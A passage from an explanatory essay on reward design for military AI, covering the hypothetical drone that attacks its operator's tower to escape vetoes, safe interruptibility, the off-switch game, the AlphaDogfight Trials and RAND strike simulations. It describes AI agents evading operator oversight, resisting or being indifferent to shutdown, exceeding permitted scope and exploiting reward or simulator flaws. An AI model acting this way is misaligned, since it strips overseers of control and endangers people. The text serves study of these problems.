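Another approach is to give the drone points for each veto it obeys. At 10 points per obeyed veto, it scores 70 + 30 = 100 by obeying and 100 by escaping, so the reward favors neither. At 9 points, escaping still scores 3 points more. At 12 points, obeying scores 106, but a veto is now worth more than a destroyed target, so the drone does best by provoking vetoes. If it proposes ten targets that the operator is bound to reject, such as vehicles parked beside a hospital, it scores 120 without firing.

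The right reward for a refusal is harder to set when attacks can fail. If an approved attack succeeds eight times in ten, it is worth 8 points on average, so giving 10 for a refusal gives the drone a reason to seek refusals. The correct reward is whatever the drone would have expected to earn had nobody intervened, which varies from target to target and changes as the drone improves. Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015 to calculate such "compensatory rewards" automatically. Orseau and Armstrong report in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that Nate Soares and colleagues then used the idea to make a large class of agents indifferent to a later change in their goals.

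An indifferent drone has no reason to attack the tower, but it also has no reason to protect it. If a route behind a ridge saves fuel worth a tenth of a point but breaks radio contact, the drone takes that route. If the radio develops a fault, the drone gains nothing by climbing to restore the signal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a similar limit in the work of Soares and colleagues, where the robot is at best indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

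### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

A learning agent can also avoid its operator's interventions without harming anyone. Orseau and Armstrong imagine a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a human has to shut the robot down outdoors and carry it back in. The shutdowns make going out less rewarding, so the robot has more reason to stay in and sort boxes, although its owners wanted the boxes outside brought in first. A drone could similarly learn to avoid areas where its operator often says no.

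Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the agent's behaviour and to make sure that the takeover does not affect what the agent learns. An agent is safely interruptible, in their sense, if it learns to behave as it should on the assumption that nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on a small detail of the learning algorithm. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of what action a will earn in situation s. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate towards

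r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received and the maximum is over all the actions available in the new situation, s′. Sarsa moves its estimate towards

r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. If the operator forces the drone to hold fire in s′, Sarsa counts the low value of holding fire, and getting into s′ starts to look like a bad idea. Q-learning counts the best action in s′ whether or not the operator allowed it, so the veto leaves no mark on the estimate.

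Orseau and Armstrong give a small example with a discount factor of 0.5. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 at every step, for a total of 1.8, or move through a second place and earn 1 at every step, for a total of 2 if nobody interrupts. In the second place, however, an interruption may force it into an action that earns nothing. If that happens at least half the time, the second route is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account never leaves the first place. Sarsa learns to do this. A one-line change to the algorithm prevents it. When an interruption occurs, the modified version updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action the operator imposed.

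The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which it can't do if the operator always intervenes at the same point. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail, with a probability that shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a mission the drone would occasionally destroy a target its operator had refused.

A weapon designer can avoid this problem by training the drone without an operator, freezing the policy and then adding the veto. A drone trained this way has never been rewarded for escaping a veto. Orseau and Armstrong accept that this works and say the real problem arises when the agent keeps learning while people interrupt it. For a weapon with a fixed policy, this seems to be the most practical answer to Hamilton's story, although the drone still selects actions that the veto blocks, as does any policy with a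 check added after training.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function, but Hamilton's drone had an incorrect one. If it were safely interruptible, it would have no reason to attack the tower, but it would still propose the same three bad targets on every run, because the method deliberately prevents it from learning from a refusal. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and they name policy search, which adjusts the policy directly and is common in robotics, as a doubtful case. Using several drones adds another complication. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which extends the idea to groups of agents, notes that making the agents interruptible may change the joint policy they learn.

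### A reason to defer

The off-switch game starts from the opposite idea, that a refusal gives the robot useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let a human decide. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is.

Suppose a drone sees a vehicle and puts a 70 per cent chance on its being a missile launcher, in which case destroying it is worth +10 to the drone's own side. There is a 30 per cent chance that it is an ambulance, and then the attack is worth −20. If the drone fires at once, the expected value is 7 − 6 = 1. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks an operator who can tell the difference, the operator approves only the good attack, and the expected value is 7. Asking is therefore worth 6 more than the best alternative. In general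 the gain from asking is

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

where U is the value of the action to the human, π(U) is the chance that the human allows it and E is the average over what the robot considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human always chooses correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The robot then has a positive reason to keep its off switch working, which no compensation scheme gave it.

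Hamilton's drone meets neither condition. It earns a fixed number of points per site, so it is certain what a site is worth, and a refusal gives it no information about whether the attack would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that treats the human as a part of the environment that sometimes switches it off at random. If the human allows the action with probability p, asking is worth only pU, which is never more than the larger of U and 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the operator this way. Giving the agent several possible reward functions would not be enough on its own, because it can average them into one unless it has a way to find out which is right.

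The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the operator in the example judges correctly with probability q, asking is worth 7q − 6(1 − q), or 13q − 6. This is more than 1, the value of firing at once, as long as q is above about 54 per cent. If the drone instead puts the probability that the target is a launcher at 99 per cent, firing at once is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 10.1q − 0.2, so asking is better only if the operator is right more than 98 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car has a clear task that the toddler does not understand.

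*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a later version of the game, in which the human communicates a preference and the robot uses it to estimate what the human wants. When the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it remains uncertain about what the human wants, and even then not always. The paper advises against building robots on machine-learning models that do not account for uncertainty.

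*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the robot's belief about the value of an action as subjective, so the belief can be wrong. A drone whose target recogniser is mistaken but 99 per cent sure would overrule an operator who is right 95 per cent of the time, in just the case where the veto matters most. An enemy who can send false refusals makes this worse, because the drone then has good reason to give every refusal less weight. The operator's authority therefore depends on how the drone rates the operator's judgement, whereas a commander wants the refusal to hold regardless, and a law that demands human control requires it to.

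### Could training have produced it?

An incentive to silence the operator has no effect on a learning agent that never comes across a way to do it. For the behavior Hamilton described to emerge, the simulator would have to include the operator as something the drone could hit. The simplest way to program a veto is a line of code that marks a target as forbidden, and destroying a communication tower would not change that line. A programmer would have to write the connection between the tower and the veto, and would presumably have thought about what happens when the tower falls. *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, a BBC article, reports that social media users suggested something similar. They thought that any such experiment, if it took place, was more likely a planned scenario than a drone choosing its own actions through machine learning.

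This argument is weaker for large simulators that other people have written. Robinson and Bridgewater report that a speaker at the same summit described a DARPA project that paired a commercial wargame with AI and ran it thousands of times or more to find the most efficient mix of forces. A game with headquarters and radio links that players can destroy might supply the connection even if the people who write the reward didn't plan it. The StarCraft II agents found an unplanned way to change who was in command when they handed their units to the game's built-in program.

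The drone would also have to stumble on the attack often enough to learn from it. Suppose the attack takes six particular choices in a row, and a drone still acting at random has a one in ten chance of making each. It would complete the sequence in one run in a million. The extra points would come only later, when the expected refusals did not arrive, and the algorithm would have to link them to the tower's destruction rather than to anything else that had happened. The attack is much easier to discover if the drone has another reason to go near the tower. If the tower stands next to a missile site, for example, drones will destroy it by accident early in training, and those runs will score higher than the rest. In the second part of Hamilton's story, the drone switches from the operator to the tower after the new penalty, which would require two such discoveries.

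All of this has to happen in training, because a drone with a fixed policy can't discover a new escape during a mission. It may still behave badly for other reasons. Benjamin Boudreaux, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Stratton and Kehrt, who investigated military AI for The War Horse, that a system outside the conditions it was trained for "might do completely unintended things". A drone that fails in unfamiliar terrain is dangerous, but it is not pursuing the 30 points.

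Critics also found the story inconsistent. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* asked whether a drone that needed permission for every attack had the operator's approval to attack him, and why the designers had not locked it out of attacking its own side. The War Zone asked whether the drone could rewrite its own parameters, and why the designers deducted points for attacking friendly forces when a geographical limit could have ruled it out. These objections are sound, because the story works only if the drone can ignore a veto and the weapon will fire without approval. If the weapon were locked until it received approval, destroying the tower would leave the drone unable to fire.

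Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that aircraft engineers always include a second computer, programmed by older methods, which can cut off the first as soon as it does something strange. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers of AI agents to build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, with privileges that the agent cannot tamper with. It also asks whoever controls the environment to reverse an agent's effects where necessary, but this advice is a poor fit for weapons because nobody can reverse a missile strike.

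If a drone's weapons stay locked until an operator approves their use, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the radio. Commanders who expect jamming may therefore want a drone that keeps operating when it receives no signal. If designers train it with a reward that counts a lack of response as approval, the drone will again earn the 30 points for cutting the link. This seems a more likely route to Hamilton's scenario than the one he described, because each decision would have a sensible military reason.

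The critics' case about stumbling is strongest for a controller that learns only by trial and error. A more general agent that knows enough about the world to plan ahead might work out that the tower relays the refusals without having attacked one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this argument to Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that a robot with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, and to Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Neither argument shows that resistance is inevitable. Orseau and Armstrong prove that even an idealised agent, one that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, can be safely interruptible. Their proof shows that such an agent could exist, but it is little evidence about the agents that companies train.

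In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents had gone beyond their permitted scope during an evaluation. The report makes the reply about general agents harder to dismiss, but it is weak evidence about a controller that turns speed, height and bearing into steering commands and decisions to fire. Such a controller has no information about towers or operators except what its training supplied. The report is more relevant to a weapon in which a general-purpose model plans the mission and instructs the controller, because that model could have information about the tower's purpose before the drone takes off.

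## The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020

Unlike Hamilton's drone, which never existed, real controllers have learned to shoot at an opponent for points. In August 2020, two of them met in the final of the AlphaDogfight Trials, a public contest in which companies' programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against one another. The winner then fought an Air Force pilot. DARPA ran the trials as a preliminary to Air Combat Evolution, a larger programme to automate dogfighting. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the goal was to earn fighter pilots' respect by showing that a program could learn their basic manoeuvres. Both finalists later described how they had built their agents, so each agent's rewards can be compared with how it fought.

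### How the contest kept score

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulation and ran the events. It also wrote practice opponents, as *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) explains. The simplest flew straight and level, and the most advanced had learned by fighting earlier copies of themselves. Eight teams, one of them a firm of four people, began work in September 2019. They fought the laboratory's opponents in November and January, then each other in a practice round in May. The first trial used simulated F-15s and the later ones used simulated F-16s, according to *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020).

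*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021), the Lockheed Martin team's account of its own entry, describes the rules. A fight lasted at most five minutes. An aircraft did damage for as long as it held its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, instead of by firing bullets. The rate of damage was highest at a distance of 500 feet and fell steadily to zero at 3,000 feet; closer than 500 feet, there was no damage. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or if it flew below the hard deck, a minimum altitude of 1,000 feet, so a program could win without damaging its opponent if the opponent flew too low. If neither aircraft had lost after five minutes, the fight was a draw.

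The simulator gave each program the exact position, speed and attitude of both aircraft. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset, and the organisers tried to give him matching information, including an icon that pointed towards his opponent when it was out of view. Neither the programs nor the pilot had to pull a trigger. Benjamin Bell, who led the development of Heron Systems' agent, said in *DARPA*, an Aviation Week article on the contest, that data on when to fire are "really sparse". The cone therefore spared the teams a difficult part of the learning problem.

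These rules leave only a few of a weapon controller's usual subgoals: damage the opponent, avoid damage and stay above the deck. The simulation had no friendly aircraft, bystanders or operator. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that the company's agent had "no way of accepting any input from a human". The Next Web quoted Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy fighter pilot, as saying that people should call her when the AI in the plane could consistently tell combatants from non-combatants.

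### Results

Heron, a company of about 30 people, won. On the last day its agent beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 in the semi-final and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4 in the final. It then beat the pilot, a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course who used the call sign Banger, in all five fights. He never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020). Lockheed's agent came second, and Pope and colleagues report that it also beat the instructor pilot 5–0.

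A win in the contest counted the same however badly damaged the winner was. Pope and colleagues report that in most of the fights in the final, Lockheed's agent did not survive the opening exchange of shots and Heron's agent finished with only a little health left. Heron's agent also lost one fight in five. An air force might accept that loss rate for cheap aircraft with nobody aboard. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could be useful as sacrificial lambs, drawing fire away from human ones. Few commanders would accept that loss rate with a pilot in each aircraft. Scoring by wins and losses gives losing one aircraft the same weight as destroying one, so teams had no reason to accept fewer kills in exchange for an agent that survived more reliably.

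### Heron's agent and the hard deck

Heron's reward was simple. Darcey told Overt Defense that it depended on the angle between the aircraft's nose and its target, the distance between them, and some other quantities derived from these. The agent trained in a league of 102 agents with different rewards and different ways of controlling the plane. Each agent learned from its own reward, and the company then picked the ones that won the most fights.

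In the earlier trials, Bell said, "our agents were hard-decking almost 50% of the time in defensive situations". A defending aircraft has to stay out of its opponent's cone and above the deck, but a turn that helps it avoid the cone may lose altitude. Suppose the aircraft has a 60 per cent chance of being shot down if it stays high, while diving escapes the opponent but carries a 45 per cent chance of dropping below the deck. Either outcome counts as one loss, so diving is the better choice, and a well-trained agent would drop below the deck in nearly half of such fights. Heron's early agents may have been making this kind of trade-off, or they may just have flown badly. Bad flying is at least as likely, since Bell said that a week before the first trial they were "not very good at flying".

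Treating the two losses as equal makes sense inside the contest, but it would be dangerous in a practice fight between real aircraft, where a pilot who is "shot down" flies home but one who hits the ground usually dies. The hard deck exists to keep a practice defeat from becoming a real crash. In such a fight, an agent trained on the contest's score would still dive as in the example above, risking a crash to avoid a harmless defeat.

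For the final, Heron focused on avoiding any hard deck violations. In the last of the five fights, Banger flew towards the ground, and Bell thought he was trying to exploit the agent's old weakness. The agent "thankfully" stayed above the deck, as Bell put it, and won. This is some evidence that Heron's work paid off, but one fight is too few to show how often the agent would have failed. The Center for Public Integrity reported that one of the four finalists crashed three times that same day.

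### Training rules that the simulation omitted

American pilots in training may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at an angle of more than 135 degrees, which rules out nearly head-on shots. The simulation included neither limit. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, told Aviation Week that both aircraft "were violating routinely". The Center for Public Integrity reported that Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents and sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision.

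Heron's agents learned to attack head-on, although the company never asked for this. According to Darcey, the agents in the league became so good at ordinary manoeuvres that many of their fights ended in draws. Agents that shot at the opponent as the two aircraft flew towards each other then won more often, and the company kept the winners. The reward, as he describes it, would not have discouraged this, because an aircraft flying straight at its opponent has a good pointing angle and a shrinking distance. The contest's scoring also favoured head-on attacks, because damage mounted fastest at exactly 500 feet, the minimum distance that pilots must keep from each other in training. An aircraft that keeps its aim on an oncoming opponent until that point will be inside the limit a moment later. Pope and colleagues list only two ways to lose, by taking damage and by flying below the minimum altitude,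 so it seems that even a collision would have carried no penalty.

The hard deck and the separation rule are both safety limits, but Heron's agent learned under only the first. Breaking the hard deck lost fights, so the engineers worked to stop the agent from doing it. By the final, the agent routinely flew too close to its opponent, which carried no penalty. The simplest explanation is that only the hard deck affected the score, though this was not a controlled experiment and the two limits differ in other ways. Only the organisers could have added the separation rule for everyone, and a team that added it to its own reward would have handicapped its agent against seven others that ignored it.

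DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping rewards based on expert knowledge often encourage behaviour that nobody intended. They preferred to start their agents on easier tasks and then make the tasks harder. Following this advice would not have removed the head-on attack. The shaping was not at fault, because the attack also did well on the contest's real score. Heron's league selected agents on their wins, so an agent rewarded only for winning, with no shaping, would have had the same reason to attack head-on.

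### Whether the rules matter in combat

There is a good defence of the omission, which is that the training rules don't apply in a real fight. Pilots observe them to avoid killing one another in practice. Banger himself said that in combat against a single enemy he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take the kind of shot that the rules forbid. CNAS's *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), from a Washington think tank, treats the head-on shot as an example of how machines may gain an advantage by fighting differently from people. (It gives the score against the human as 15–0, where DARPA and the organisers give 5–0.)

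Banger replied to the defence that rules become habits. He said he might not be comfortable putting his aircraft where it could hit something, or taking a shot from the front, "and the AI would exploit that". If he is right, the 5–0 result is partly due to the pilot's years of safety training, which the program lacked. This cannot fully explain the result, because Javorsek said that both aircraft broke the limits.

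The separation rule also has a purpose in combat. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and draw metal into the engine. In the simulation, the fight ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, so the winner never encountered debris. An agent trained there could not learn this reason to keep its distance from an enemy.

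The defence is weakest for the first use the Air Force had in mind. According to Aviation Today (2020), General James Holmes, then head of Air Combat Command, said he would try such agents first in aggressor squadrons, which play the enemy in exercises against crewed aircraft. The training rules apply in those exercises, and a head-on pass at 100 feet endangers a real pilot.

Darcey also said that people would not make these head-on passes, and that if Heron's agent fought beside a human wingman and expected the wingman to make one, it "is going to have a problem". The reward did not include predictability to a friendly pilot because no friendly pilot was present. The best answer may be to train one policy under both exercise and wartime rules and let it observe which are in force, so that it can keep its distance in an exercise and come closer in war. But its peacetime behaviour would then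 depend on somebody choosing the right setting before every flight.

### Lockheed's three policies

Lockheed's engineers trained three policies separately rather than trying to put all their goals into one reward function. Each policy could fight a whole battle alone. The engineers then trained a fourth policy, the selector, to choose among the three ten times a second. They kept the three fighting policies fixed while the selector learned.

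The team trained one policy, which it called Control Zone, to get behind the opponent and stay there without being shaken off. Its reward rose when it pointed at the opponent from behind and closed the distance, and fell when the opponent did the same to it. It also lost reward for coming within the opponent's aim, for overshooting and for flying too low. The overshooting term penalised getting too close only when the policy was behind the opponent, to help it keep a good position, so it did nothing to prevent a head-on collision.

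The other two policies were shooters. Their rewards covered pointing at the opponent, hitting it, not being hit and staying above the deck, but ignored the angle to the opponent's tail. Pope and colleagues explain that the shooters therefore learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. A shot from behind, which leaves the opponent unable to reply, earned no more reward than a similar shot from in front. Heron's reward, as Darcey describes it, also ignored this angle, and the two teams seem to have developed the same behaviour independently.

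The aggressive shooter received a larger reward for a hit at close range than for one from farther away, and a larger penalty for the opponent's close shots than for distant ones. The conservative shooter's rewards and penalties for shots did not depend on distance in this way. It would take a weak shot to keep a good position and tried equally hard to avoid being hit at any range. The two policies had the same goals but gave different weights to doing damage and avoiding it. The engineers set these weights partly by eye. A former pilot and an Air Force officer watched recordings of the fights, and the team adjusted the rewards until the behaviour looked right, much as the designers of self-driving cars did in the review by Knox and colleagues.

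This design has a practical advantage over a single weighted sum. Engineers can give the selector a policy that no set of weights would choose, such as policy B in the earlier example. They can also add a policy to fix a weakness without retraining the others. Against each opponent, Lockheed's full agent won at least as often as its best single policy, and against many it won much more often. Pope and colleagues conclude that the selector found new strategies by combining the policies. Combining them could also produce failures that no single policy had.

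### Why the selector needed its own altitude penalty

All three policies had learned to avoid the hard deck, but the engineers also put an altitude penalty in the selector's reward. Without it, the selector might have learned to switch between policies in ways that made the aircraft fly too low.

For example, suppose an aircraft is 900 feet above the deck and sinking at 200 feet a second. Two policies can each pull it out in three seconds, one by rolling left and the other by rolling right. Each loses 600 feet, so either is safe. But if the selector switches policies after two seconds, when the first needed only one more, the aircraft has already lost 400 feet, and the new policy loses another 600 feet in its own recovery. The total loss is 1,000 feet, so the aircraft goes through the deck.

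Neither policy made a mistake as measured by its own reward. Each had learned to avoid danger in flights where it kept control throughout, and the switch put the second policy in a position it would never have reached by itself. Testing each policy separately would not have revealed the problem.

A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe, and this applies to limits on harm as well as to altitude. Suppose a weapon has two attack policies, and each stops once it has caused a harm of 2 in a run. If each policy counts only the harm it caused itself, a selector that uses both can cause a harm of 4 without either policy exceeding its limit. The limit therefore has to apply to the total harm caused by the combined system.

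Lockheed's individual policies sometimes lost fights by flying below the minimum altitude, even without a selector switching between them. The team tested 13 versions of the full agent in 100 fights each against the aggressive shooter flying alone and 100 each against the conservative one. Over these 2,600 fights, the single policies lost 51 this way and the full agents lost 29. Adding a selector clearly did not cause a large increase in such losses. However, the lower figure does not prove that switching is safer, because the full agents were stronger and probably spent less time defending themselves.

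It is also hard to tell how much the selector's altitude penalty helped. In 300 test fights, some of them against an early version of the full agent, one version trained without the penalty lost 3 to the deck. Versions with the penalty lost between 0 and 7, and the one Lockheed entered in the contest lost none. The version without the penalty also lacked the term for pointing at the opponent, so even a large difference would have been hard to interpret. The case for the penalty therefore depends more on the reasoning about switches than on these figures.

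Enough damage to the opponent can outweigh an altitude penalty in the selector's reward. The selector can also choose only among the policies it has, so it cannot save the aircraft when none of them can recover. Pope and colleagues note that the terrain-avoidance systems in use on aircraft follow fixed rules. A similar fixed-rule check, placed between the selector and the controls, would cover every combination of policies, including those the engineers had not imagined.

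### Victories that Lockheed's agent gave away

In the final, Lockheed's agent got its opponent into the cone 7 per cent more often than Heron's agent did, but from farther away, so it did less damage each time. Within about 800 feet, it tended to stop attacking and move into a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Lockheed's agent could generally gain the advantage if it survived the opening exchange, but it usually did not.

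Pope and colleagues trace this partly to a decision made in training. Fights between the shooters often ended almost at once and left little to learn from, so the engineers gave both aircraft ten times the normal health. The team suspects that this taught the agent to value its future position over immediate damage. This makes sense in a long fight, where there will be another chance to shoot, but in the contest there often was not.

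The engineers also left the opponent's health out of both the agent's observations and its reward, although the simulator provided it. A hit that would have taken the last 5 per cent of the opponent's health and won the fight earned no more than the same hit at the beginning. The team writes that it had "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories". To correct the mistake, they would have needed to change the observations as well as the reward, because an agent that cannot tell when its opponent is nearly beaten cannot learn to behave differently then.

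Pope and colleagues argue that their agent could still make a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation matters most and head-on attacks are not feasible. Their team finished second, so they had an interest in making this claim, and the contest did not test it. Still, a different scoring rule could plausibly have changed the ranking. If the organisers had deducted points for the damage each winner took, Heron's narrow victories would have scored much lower, though both companies would then have trained different agents.

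### What the simulator may have contributed

Fortune (2020) reported that Javorsek attached "plenty of caveats and disclaimers" to the result. He had noticed some peculiar behaviour in the fights and worried that Heron's agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave it an advantage. The agents that held a plane still in the game River Raid had found this kind of flaw. Nobody has shown that Heron's agent found one, but even a simulator without bugs can give an agent an unfair advantage by being more orderly than the real world.

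The clearest example is the agent's exact information about its opponent. Justin Mock, a weapons school graduate who commentated on the final, called the agent's aim "superhuman" but said that the simulation was still a long way from real F-16 combat training. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* makes the same objection in more detail. In a real aircraft, the agent would have needed perfect vision in every direction and an instant calculation of angles and energy to get the information the simulator supplied. Sensor errors would probably harm a head-on attack more than a chase from behind, because the agent must keep an oncoming jet within a narrow cone with a collision seconds away. If so, the head-on attacks, which broke the training rules, also depended most on the simulator.

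Lockheed's engineers discovered by accident that tiny numerical differences could change the result of a fight. When they ran an agent on a different type of graphics processor from the one it had trained on, identical inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. The agent acted 50 times a second, so the differences accumulated and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and fixed the problem by cutting off the later decimals. Real sensors make errors far larger than a millionth, and an agent trained without sensor errors may have learned a way of fighting that works only without them.

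The simulation was also unfair to the agent. Banger did not have to endure the forces that such hard turns would put on a pilot's body, and he could adapt from one fight to the next, while the agent could not learn during the event. Javorsek told Fortune that the pilots in DARPA's programme were unwilling to rely on simulation alone. GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* reports that the programme later flew the X-62A in a mock dogfight against a human pilot.

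## RAND's simulated strikes on air defences

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, each agent flew one aircraft against one opponent and had to survive to win. A strike on an air-defence site often needs several aircraft with different jobs, and what is safest for one may endanger another. In the RAND study *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) used learning agents to plan highly simplified missions of this kind.

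The team connected open-source learning software to AFSIM, a standard US Defense Department combat simulator. In the simulated missions, a strike aircraft faced a surface-to-air missile site with help from a jammer, which interferes with the site's radar, or a decoy, which attracts its attention. The agents learned to cooperate, and the strike aircraft took advantage of the jammer's or decoy's effect on the site. But Zhang and colleagues concluded that reward functions can change an agent's behaviour drastically, "in often unexpected ways", and that designers must take care to capture risk and intent in them.

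### Close enough to jam, far enough to survive

A jammer works better as it gets closer to the radar, but the missiles also become more dangerous to it. It therefore has to come close enough to be useful and stay far enough away to survive. Suppose it can fly at one of three distances, with these invented chances:

| Jammer's distance | Site destroyed | Jammer lost | Strike aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
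| Far | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Middle | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Near | 90% | 50% | 5% |

If the agent's only reward is 10 points for destroying the site, it flies the jammer in close, where it averages 9 points but loses the jammer in half the missions. The designers might then deduct 10 points for a lost jammer. The far, middle and near positions now score 2, 5 and 4, so the agent keeps the jammer at the middle distance. If the designers decide that jammers are too valuable to risk even there and raise the penalty to 50, the scores become 2, 1 and −16. The jammer then stays far away and is never lost, but the site shoots down the strike aircraft in six missions out of ten. The designers left the strike aircraft out of the reward, so the agent protects the jammer even though this endangers the strike aircraft.

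The obvious fix is to deduct 10 points for losing either aircraft. The scores are then −4, 3 and 3.5, and the jammer flies in close again. Extending the 10-point penalty from the jammer alone to both aircraft therefore nearly doubles losses, from 0.3 aircraft per mission to 0.55. The agent is correctly maximising its score, because the extra losses lower the score by 2.5 points on average, while the better chance of destroying the site raises it by 3.

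Whether this is a bad result depends on what the commander wants. If the strike aircraft has a pilot and the jammer does not, flying the jammer in close may be right, because it cuts the pilot's risk from one in five to one in twenty. If both are uncrewed and jammers are scarce, the middle distance looks better. A penalty per aircraft reflects this difference only if the designers set it separately for each type. Even then, a fixed penalty is the same for losing the last jammer as for losing one of six. Zhang and colleagues expected trained algorithms to adapt fairly easily to changes in the number and location of aircraft, but an agent can find a good route for a new force and still assign the wrong value to each aircraft in it.

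Decoys also need different treatment, because a decoy that draws a missile away from the strike aircraft has done its job, and a large penalty for losing it would train it to stay out of range.

A weighted sum can favour the jammer's middle distance, unlike policy B in the earlier example. If only the jammer's loss is penalised, any penalty between 7.5 and 40 points makes that distance score highest. The difficulty is choosing the terms and their sizes. For example, a shaping reward of 1 point for every minute the jammer blinds the radar would bring back the problem of the StarCraft II agents that let enemy shields recover. The aircraft would together earn 15 points by destroying the site in the fifth minute (5 for jamming and 10 for destroying it), but 30 by jamming it for half an hour and leaving it intact.

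### A bad reward or a failure to learn

Some bad behaviour comes from the learning algorithm rather than the reward. Zhang and colleagues found that basic reinforcement-learning algorithms can be inefficient and prone to learning collapse, in which an improving agent loses what it learned. Collapse can be self-reinforcing because the agent produces its own training data. If one oversized update turns a policy that usually reaches the target into one that flies away from it, the next rollouts contain few successes to learn from. Proximal policy optimisation limits how much each update can change the policy, and the team considered it a step towards solving these problems.

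The two kinds of failure can produce the same behaviour. At a penalty of 50 points, a jammer that hangs back is following the best policy, and more training will only make it do so more consistently. At a penalty of 10, the same jammer earns 2 points when it could earn 5, so training has failed. Designers who mistake this second case for excessive caution might halve the penalty to 5. Once training worked, the jammer would fly in close, because the near position would score 6.5 and the middle one 5.5.

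One easy test is to write a sensible plan by hand and score it with the same reward function. If it scores higher than the agent's plan, the agent has not learned well enough. If it scores lower, either the reward function gives points for something the designers don't want or the agent has found a better plan than theirs.

*Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a separate RAND study, includes an experiment that shows how to tell the causes apart. In a modified version of StarCraft II, an agent positioned an aircraft to identify two moving ground units, one friendly and one hostile, rather than attack them. It earned a reward for identifying a unit correctly five or more times in a row. That reward alone would have encouraged the agent to stay with one unit forever, so after more than ten correct identifications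 in a row of the same unit, it could earn a larger reward for exploring others.

With a perfect sensor, the agent learned to observe both units and came close to the maximum score after about 50 hours of in-game training. With a sensor that became less accurate at a distance, it had still not learned to observe both after 200 hours. The researchers also trained an agent with the same poor sensor and gave it advice from a separate program, which calculated where the aircraft should go to get the most informative view. This agent did learn to observe both units, though more slowly than with a perfect sensor. The unaided agent had therefore failed to find better behaviour that was possible under the same reward. Without this comparison, someone might have blamed the reward for making it too attractive to stay with one unit.

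The noise probably made the reward too rare to learn from. At long range, the sensor identified units correctly only half the time. If each reading was independent, five correct identifications in a row would happen once in 32 attempts, and eleven in a row once in 2,048. The reward formula was the same as before, but an agent that began by flying at random would seldom have received a reward.

A conventional optimiser can provide a stricter benchmark than a handwritten plan. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND volume on mission planning that Zhang co-wrote, Scholl, Briggs and colleagues (2024) compared a learned planner with an optimiser on routes through defended airspace. The learned planner typically did worse. The team did not find this surprising, since optimisers are built for well-defined problems, and noted that an optimised plan solves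 only a static problem, whereas a learned planner can respond when a new threat appears. Still, the comparison suggests that a poor route from a learned planner may well be a failure of learning, which engineers should rule out before they change the reward.

Stronger agents will make this mistake less common, but they can also expose faults in the reward, as Pan and colleagues found. When the agent hangs back at a penalty of 10, it may be harder to notice that the designers forgot to account for the strike aircraft.

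### Where the risk figures come from

An agent's caution depends on its reward and on how dangerous the simulator makes each position. Zhang and colleagues point out that air forces have flown very few real missions against air defences by machine-learning standards, and that virtually all of those missions succeeded. Their records contain little information about how missions fail, so estimates of the chance of loss have to come largely from simulation.

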